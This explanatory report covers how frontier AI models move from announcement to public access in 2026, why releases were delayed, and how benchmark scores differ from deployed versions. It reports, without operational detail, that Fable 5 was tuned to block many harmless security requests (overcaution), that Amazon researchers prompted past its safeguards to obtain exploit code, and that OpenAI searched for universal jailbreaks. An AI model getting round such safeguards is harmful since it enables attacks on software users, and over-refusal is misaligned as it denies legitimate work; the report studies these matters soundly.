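# Announced and publicly accessible frontier AI models, and how their capabilities are compared

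## What do "frontier", "announced" and "publicly accessible" mean?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose capability is at or near the highest of any model at a given date. Companies often announce these models before the public can use them, and some models never reach the public. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October 2026 on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results published by the company Artificial Analysis. Constantin reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026) that only a small group of cyber defenders, teams that protect computer systems from attack, could use it at the time. Google's ordinary paying customers had Gemini 4 Argon, released to them two weeks earlier.

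"Frontier" is a relative word, so a model can drop out of the frontier without changing, because better ones arrive. There is no agreed standard for how close a model must be to the best ones to count as frontier, and companies often apply the word to their own products. For example, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced the model as Google's "next frontier model".

An announced model is simply one whose developer has publicly stated that it exists. "Released" is more ambiguous because it doesn't specify who can use the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, but Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners.

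### The stages of access

A new model is first used only inside the company that trained it. Staff write code and generate data with it and run experiments on it, and outsiders normally hear nothing about it. Many models are never meant to be released. Anthropic told Axios for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". One of these was Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and for agentic work, meaning longer tasks in which a model acts through software tools.

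In August 2026 Anthropic described Model 2 in a published risk report and said it had no current plans to release it externally. That put Model 2 at the next stage, where the public knows about a model but nobody outside the company can use it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the document, quotes the company's estimate that Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic's own report also mentions a Model 1, broadly similar to Mythos 5, which the company did not expect to use widely even in-house.

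Under restricted access, the developer or a government selects the organisations or people who may use a model. Claude Mythos 5.2 is at this stage. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply, and only those that pass the company's vetting get access. Google planned to use a comparable scheme to widen access to Carbon beyond the first few defenders. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of eligible defenders. Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, lists the conditions as an application form, a background check, a login that resists phishing, logging of all use and a ban on passing the access on. Within a partner organisation, only the security staff may use the models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases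 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI similarly limits unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

In a limited preview, the developer lets some customers use a model that it does not yet treat as a finished product, and it may change or end the arrangement. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was available only to certain customers, in what Anthropic called a "limited-release research preview". Access was also restricted, since Anthropic had chosen those customers. Strictly, a model can be both because "restricted" refers to who can use it and "preview" to how settled the product is. The press does not always keep the terms apart. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) uses "limited preview" for the two weeks when the cyber defenders had Carbon.

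At general availability, any ordinary customer in a served country can use the model. Customers use it through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model for a fee based on volume. Claude Fable 5.2 went straight to this stage on 9 November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so one trained model can be at two stages at once under two names. The safeguards can also change which model answers a request. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it set up a safeguard fallback, in which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over any request that the filters blocked.

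The last stage is open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. In November, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, downloaded Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran it on a laptop. A model that small is some way behind the frontier, but developers also publish the weights of much larger models.

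A publicly accessible model can also be withdrawn. Fable 5 had been generally available for three days when, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, so it restricted even in-house access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations. A developer can hardly recall an open-weight model in this way, because other people already have copies on their own machines.

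### What "accessible" depends on

General availability still leaves many people out. Gemini 4 Carbon became generally available on 10 November, when *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". But consumers needed Google's AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* describes different terms for Fable 5.2. The table compares the terms for an individual in the United States in early December 2026.

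| What the person has | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | No | No |
| Cheaper paid plan | No | Only by buying usage credits on top |
| Plan at $100 a month | Yes, with daily limits in Google Search | Yes, for up to half of the weekly allowance |
| Paid API account | $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens | $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens |

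A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. At these prices, a long question of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 2,000 cost 8 cents on Carbon and 16 cents on Fable 5.2. The cost is higher if the model reasons at length first, since developers bill that reasoning as output. Someone who would never pay $100 a month can therefore still ask either model a hard question cheaply, if they are willing to set up a developer account. Most people are not, so in practice they can use the models only through the app.

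Anthropic lists its Fable models as available on all paid plans, while Willison (2026) warned readers in July that the $20-a-month subscription would not give them Fable 5. Both are right, because $20 subscribers can use the model but pay extra each time, as the row for cheaper plans shows. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, Fable 5.2 stayed off for at least the first week unless an administrator switched it on.

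Access also depends on location. To use Carbon in Google Search, a subscriber must be at least 18 and live in a supported country. In October, as Cornelißen noted, Google had given no information about availability in the European Union. After the wider opening, Newzroom dot Africa's *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises* (2026) asked whether Carbon would run from data centres in Africa, how long the delay would be if it did not, and how much transferring data across borders would add to the cost. Google had not replied when the article came out. A business in Nairobi might officially have access and still find the model too slow or too expensive for its purpose.

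### How testers measure a model

Testers compare models by giving them the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, and the score is the share of correct answers.

A language model on its own only continues text, so testers run it with software called a harness. The harness supplies the prompt and any tools, such as a web browser, enforces time limits, allows or forbids retries, and collects the answer. These details can change a score substantially. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, uses a harness called Inspect. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch's setup accepts only answers given as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. Some older models did not follow this format and got no credit for those questions. One of them,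 Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so its score is a poor measure of the model's knowledge of science.

Recent models can also work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much computation they use to do so. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI review of the June release, lists five levels for Fable 5: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. More effort generally means a higher score, a longer wait and a higher cost, so a score means little unless the tester also reports the effort level.

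Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and several checkpoints may have the same product name. A tester with early access may therefore be using a different checkpoint from a customer who signs up a month later.

Chance also affects scores, since a model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Testers therefore average several runs to get pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves on the first attempt. If a model solves 120, 126 and 117 of 200 tasks in three runs, its pass@1 is 121 out of 200, or 60.5%. Allowing several attempts can raise the score a lot. A model with an even chance of solving each task has a pass@1 of 50%, but if a task counts as solved when any of four independent attempts succeeds, the same model scores 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Developers do not always report pass@1. Google's 2025 result for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SWE-bench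 Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, came from a harness that made several attempts and had the model re-score them.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time, through contamination and saturation. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model score well from memory. Saturation occurs when the top models score so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. For example, Epoch AI cautioned that many models had trained on material that might overlap with MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, and it added a harder set of problems as scores neared the maximum.

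### Two different questions

The "best" AI model can mean the most capable one in existence or the most capable one that a given person can use today. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the second varies from person to person. In mid-August 2026, counting only Anthropic's models, the most capable model available to an engineer at the company was Model 2. For a security team at an approved US organisation it was Mythos 5, and for a subscriber paying $100 a month it was Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more requests blocked. A person with a free account could not use any of these three models.

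Outsiders can check an answer to the question about use, because an independent tester can buy the same access as customers and run the benchmarks. The question about existence is much harder. Epoch AI's own tests cover only models it can run, so they include no results for Gopher and PaLM, which DeepMind and Google built in 2021 and 2022 and at first kept in-house. An answer would also have to include models that no company has mentioned yet. Even announced models can't always be compared. When Axios reported on Model 2, OpenAI was slowing the release of its own model, Astra, and no outsider could have run the two side by side.

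## Why are some models announced before the public can use them, and how long does the wait last?

Developers announce some models early mainly because they fear the models could help people break into computer systems. They want time to test safeguards, or to let defenders use the model first. In 2026 the public often waited about two weeks. The gap between announcement and general availability was 13 days for three prominent models from OpenAI and Google, and 63 days for Anthropic's Mythos class.

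### Release dates in 2026

| Model | Announced | First outside users | General availability | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Partners in Project Glasswing | Never; Claude Fable 5, of the same class, opened on 9 June | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Ordinary paying customers | 9 June, but offline from 12 June to 1 July | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | A small group of trusted partners | 9 July | 13 |
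| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | A small group of testers | 13 October | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | A small group of cyber defenders | 10 November | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Ordinary paying customers | 9 November | 0 |

The 63-day figure measures how long the public waited for a model of Mythos Preview's class, since Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Fable 5 blocks many cybersecurity requests, so for people who wanted that ability, the wait did not end in June. Because of Fable 5's withdrawal, lasting access began only on 1 July, 85 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

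Google's two waits were the same length. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that access would start with a very limited group focused on cyber defence and widen once Google was convinced that the model was robust enough. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced 13 days later that the model was opening to developers, businesses and consumers. Carbon followed the same pattern, and both waits ran from a Wednesday to a Tuesday. That looks more like a planned schedule than testing that happened to take the same time twice. However, these are only two cases, and Google may have planned for two weeks while keeping the option of a longer delay.

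The table leaves out waits that have not ended, so an average of the completed waits would be too low. A model that its developer never opens to the public, such as Anthropic's Model 2, has no figure in the last column. Some specialised models may never get one either. On 21 July, for example, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a model for finding software flaws, which Google limited to governments and trusted partners.

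The table measures waits from a model's announcement, so it doesn't establish that the public waits longer for new models now than in the early days of chatbots. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 and opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers the same day, which the table counts as a wait of zero. But OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, about seven months before the public knowingly had access to it.

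By that measure, waits have grown from nothing to two weeks or two months. The dates in the table start at the announcement, so they can't show whether the whole period from the end of training to release has also grown. A model with a 13-day public wait could have reached customers much sooner after training than GPT-4 did. The change in what the public hears is clearer. GPT-4 spent its seven months out of public view, whereas Google published Argon's test results while almost nobody could use it.

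### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations the model to find and repair flaws in important software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) described the members as a consortium of technology companies and called the decision not to sell the model unusual. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, better than all but the most skilled human researchers.

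The argument for giving defenders access first depends on how long repairs take. Knowing about a flaw is as useful for exploiting it as for fixing it. But programmers must write and test a fix, and users must install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without it. If both sides get a much better flaw-finding model on the same day, the attacker can act sooner, so early access gives defenders time to search for flaws first. Popa and Flynn gave a similar reason for Google's cyber model, warning that AI agents are becoming able to find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them.

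Google set up a standing channel for early access, the Fairwind Program, in September (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The value of a two-week head start is less clear. A large software company can scan and patch its own servers in that time, but many organisations install updates slowly, and a small hospital outside the programme gets no early access, so the head start would be weak protection on its own.

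Developers also use the wait to build safeguards. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes the company's plan from April. Anthropic did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it eventually wanted to offer models of that class at scale. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test and improve them on a forthcoming Claude Opus model, which posed less risk.

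Some evidence suggests that Anthropic used the time this way. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. The main result was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and stop the model from answering requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, a programmer with an innocent question about a security bug was more likely to get no answer from Fable 5, which was one drawback of releasing the model in June.

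*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes a comparable system (OpenAI, 2026). Classifiers check the model's output as it appears, and if they detect a possible violation, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards on many different requests. Another purpose of the preview was to learn from its first users whether legitimate security work could proceed without too many refusals and delays.

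### Government requests and orders

Before launching that preview, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. The government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI told the government who they were.

The company complied but objected in the same announcement. It wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from many defenders who need them. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wide release within weeks.

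GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below "Critical", OpenAI's highest danger threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it started with so few users because of the government's request, but the request was not the only cause of the delay. OpenAI said it was also releasing the model in phases because tests cannot capture every way of using a model.

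The request came while the government was still working out a general procedure. On 2 June 2026 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

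An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials pushed for 14 days. The 30 days come before even the trusted partners get the model, so they may well pass before the public has heard of it. A developer that used all 30 days could add a month to the real wait without changing the number of days in the table above.

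The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, however, the government showed that it could take a model off the market without licensing, when its export control directive on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

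The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had used prompts to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that other models could do the same. It tested several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If that is right, the suspension did very little to reduce people's ability to hack, since anyone who wanted this particular help could get it from another model. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The tests also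 covered only the technique in the Amazon report, so they don't rule out a more dangerous one.

Anthropic and the government then worked on a fix for about two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extremely strong. On 26 June, the day of OpenAI's preview, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

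### Cost and competition

Large models are expensive to run, and a developer may not have enough chips to serve every customer at once. The evidence that this delays launches is weaker than the evidence for the other reasons, and most of it comes from how developers ration models after release. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could at first use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, but later they had to buy usage credits.

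Google sells Argon to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans, according to Google DeepMind, but among consumers it opened Carbon only to Ultra subscribers. Keverenge reports that Carbon uses more tokens because it explores problems at greater length and checks its own work, and that Google gave no date for bringing it to cheaper plans. Customers on those plans are in effect still waiting, and cost is a plausible reason. OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol running on Cerebras chips, but said that only select customers would have access while it expanded capacity.

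Competition gives developers a reason to announce models early and to open access soon afterwards. Schenck noted that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both arrived in the days before Argon's announcement. Google had no new model ready for its customers that week, but it could publish Argon's scores and tell them what was coming. A business about to sign a contract with a rival might then decide to wait. Carbon's announcement could have had the same effect, because Google's customers had known about Carbon for almost two weeks when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, one day before Carbon opened.

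This evidence is circumstantial, and companies rarely give such a motive. Developers are under more obvious pressure to release a model quickly, since one that only a few defenders can use brings in little money, and a competitor may overtake it before it goes on sale. Without that pressure, developers might well take longer than 13 days to test their safeguards.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse had improved. Models already on sale stayed available, including Fable 5.2, then three weeks old. The pause has no fixed end date, so nobody can say how long the next wait will be.

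Amodei announced two other delays at the same time. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research into more capable AI, a rule it presented as an experiment.

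Amodei said that no incident had prompted these steps. He argued in the essay that AI now surpasses people in one field after another, so developers must slow down enough to handle the risks. He still rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Anthropic therefore continues its smaller-scale research. If that work produces better models while the release pause lasts, the gap between the company's models and those its customers can use will widen.

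Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, led with the training delay, and much of the debate focused on it too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with an international agreement. The pause on releases has a different purpose, to keep outsiders from misusing a model that Anthropic already has, so it shouldn't be judged by how much it slows research.

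### Is it publicity?

Critics suspect these restrictions are a form of advertising. Calling a product too dangerous to sell makes it sound powerful, and outsiders can't easily check the claim because they can't use the product. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's public warnings get it accused of hype.

The launch of Mythos Preview gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had done so for a model it was not offering commercially. The usage credits gave access to large technology companies, which could later become major customers. Axios pointed out that Anthropic went from treating existing safeguards as insufficient to releasing a public version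 in less than three months.

Willison was not one of the trusted partners, but he found the security risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That supports Anthropic's concern about attacks more than its largest claims for the model.

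The three-month turnaround also has an innocent explanation. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 came with them. Restricting the model also very likely cost Anthropic money, since it kept a finished model from paying customers for two months. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though this is the company's own account.

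The accusation of seeking publicity fits OpenAI's preview poorly, because the government had asked for the limit and OpenAI complained about it in its announcement. A wish for attention might explain why Anthropic announced Mythos Preview so prominently. It explains the wait less well, since Anthropic could have had plenty of attention, and more revenue, by selling the model in April.

### Longer waits in Europe

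The waits described so far end when a model opens in its developer's main market, and customers elsewhere may have to wait longer. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compared release dates in those markets with dates in the United States for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the European Union late or not at all. For the United Kingdom, the figure was 7%.

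Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The best models of their day nearly always arrived on time. The researchers identified the leading model at each date using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's estimate of how capable models are. The UK never waited for the leading model, and the EU waited only once, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus without opening its web app there. That delay lasted 71 days, longer than the world waited for a Mythos-class model. It mainly affected people who wanted the chat app, because European developers could use Claude 3 Opus through the API from launch.

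The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays, a count that seems to include a model twice if it missed both markets. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than models that handle only text. Nine delays had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

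The causes of the delays are less certain than the number of delays. GovAI called its attributions tentative, and a company whose product isn't ready may find it convenient to blame a regulator. Comparing the EU with the UK helps identify the causes, because the EU had more delays even though British and European data protection law are broadly similar. The researchers attribute this to stricter enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the rules apply to AI. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model, but their data end before August 2026, when the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable.

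Delays became rarer over time. The researchers found no delays in either market for models released publicly in the first five months of 2026. Several other models, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations. After the June export controls, GovAI suggested that US national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the US government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

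## Is the model that was tested the model people can use?

Often the tested model is only similar to the one people can use. Developers usually publish scores on the day they announce a model, and the system they tested may be a different checkpoint from the product, run without the product's safeguards, or reason for longer than any customer's version can. The developer may also have changed the product since the test. Some of these differences change a score by less than a point, but in one cybersecurity test below, the gap is about 80 points out of 100.

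### Different checkpoints

The name Claude Mythos Preview referred to both an early internal checkpoint at Anthropic and a much stronger version that the company gave to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's June review attributes part of the dispute over the model to confusion between the two.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, but some of those tests used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Sceptics had pointed to the matching results and noted that anyone could buy GPT-5.5, yet no catastrophe had followed. If the two models were equally capable, Anthropic had little reason to keep its own from the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then ran the April version on Cooling Tower, its simulated attack on an industrial control system.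 The April version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

Several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version were too easy for both, which also hid the difference between them. ExploitBench, a newer test, is harder. Models try to build attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and they earn "flags" for each step towards a working attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos Preview earned 69% of the available flags and GPT-5.5 earned 34%. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index also puts the April version well ahead. Epoch doesn't estimate how much of the confusion came from the checkpoint and how much from the easy tests.

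The same problem arose with the next model, Mythos 5. AISI tested early checkpoints and concluded that they performed about as well as Mythos Preview. They completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had, but never completed Cooling Tower. Anthropic tested the final version on other benchmarks and found it modestly better than Mythos Preview. The model may have improved after AISI got its copies, or the two sets of tests may measure different skills, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

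Outside testers will probably keep getting early checkpoints, because their findings can influence a launch only if they start before it, when the final checkpoint may not exist yet.

### OpenAI's o3, previewed and released

OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024 and released a model of that name in April 2025. Outsiders measured both, so the previewed model can be compared with the released one.

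| Benchmark | o3 as previewed, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle; 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low effort; 53% at medium effort |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% |

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI models found hard. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind it, tested the preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles at two levels of computing power. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that each puzzle cost about $26 with 6 samples, meaning separate runs at the same puzzle. With 1,024 samples, each puzzle cost about $4,560 and the score was 12 points higher. ARC Prize noted that it could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

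Nobody could buy that system, and OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products and also able to read images. The released model had less computing power for each question. The preview had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, whereas OpenAI had not trained the released model on them directly. The fall in the score from 75.7% to 53% therefore has at least three possible causes, and the published figures can't separate their effects.

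Testing the released model at high effort might have narrowed the gap, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives no official score for that setting. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to return answers to easy puzzles first, and ARC Prize warned readers not to use the figure.

FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. The Decoder reported OpenAI's December score for o3 as 25.2%, while most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published a score of about 10% for the released model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* pointed out that both the model and the set of problems had changed in between.

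According to Gülen (2025), OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". But OpenAI promoted the 25% result, and the model customers could use in April scored closer to 10%. Neither number is comparable with current FrontierMath scores, because in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

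### Tests without the safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, so any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards or chance. In Fable 5, a small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. It passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, and whether the request is blocked depends on both results. These safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and the development of rival frontier models.

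When a question is refused in Anthropic's apps, the most recent Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 in June) answers instead, though its answer can be weaker. The user sees a notice when this happens. Through the API, a company's own software receives only a reason for the refusal unless its developers have turned this fallback on.

Anthropic ran some benchmarks with the safeguards, some without, and a few both ways. In the table below, the first three tests are about hacking and the other four cover programming and general computer use.

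| Test | Mythos 5 (no extra safeguards) | Fable 5 (with safeguards) | Opus 4.8 (the fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 88.4% | Not reported | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, flags captured | 78% | Not reported | 40% |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | Not reported | 78.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
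| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave each model a set of known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn one into an attack that could steal a secret. Mythos 5 produced a complete exploit in 221 of 250 trials. Opus 4.8 often made partial progress but rarely produced a complete exploit.

Anthropic left the Fable 5 column empty for hacking because the filters fired so consistently that it considered Fable 5's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a budget of 300, so Fable 5 may have done some useful work before Opus 4.8 took over. Even so, a security researcher who subscribes to Fable 5 and wants a Firefox exploit should expect a success rate near 9%, not 88%. The rate would probably be lower still through the API with default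 settings, because no other model would take over the blocked task.

The safeguards reduced performance very little in ordinary programming. Fable 5 kept nearly all of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on both versions of SWE-bench.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks that models carry out by typing commands, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had performed as usual on the trials it took over, and Mythos 5 as usual on the rest, the total would have been about 86.9%. The filters may trigger handovers mostly on tasks where Mythos 5 has its biggest advantage, or a model that takes over halfway through a task may do worse than one that starts it. Some of the difference could also be luck.

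A difference of a few points on a benchmark can decide which company ranks first. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench with OpenAI's own harness. Mythos 5 scored 4.6 points higher, but Fable 5, the version ordinary customers could buy, scored only 0.9 points higher.

Buyers can't always predict which tasks the filters will block. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, which sounds like ordinary software engineering. Anthropic reported scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 but no scores for Fable 5, because the cybersecurity filters block that kind of work.

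Constantin reported that Google also ran Gemini 4 Carbon's three outside cybersecurity tests with the guardrails off. Google's published table doesn't include scores with them on. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which measures finding real flaws, 54.8% on ExploitGym, which measures exploiting them, and 71.0% on CWE-bench, which measures repairing them. Google DeepMind lists the same three figures on its page for Gemini 4, which now advertises the model to the public. A subscriber can't tell from these figures how much the guardrails lower Carbon's scores. The guardrails might affect repairs only slightly and exploits a lot, but someone would have to test the public version to find out.

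### More effort than customers can buy

Each level of reasoning effort has its own score and price. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, moving the released o3 from low to medium effort raised its score from 1.9% to 2.9% and roughly doubled the cost per task, from $1.22 to $2.52.

Raising a model's effort setting doesn't always improve its results. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5 scored 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at each of the next three levels. The highest of those levels used about 100,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 42,000 at low effort. On Vending-Bench, Fable 5 did better at high effort than at max. Anthropic first published this detail incorrectly, then corrected it.

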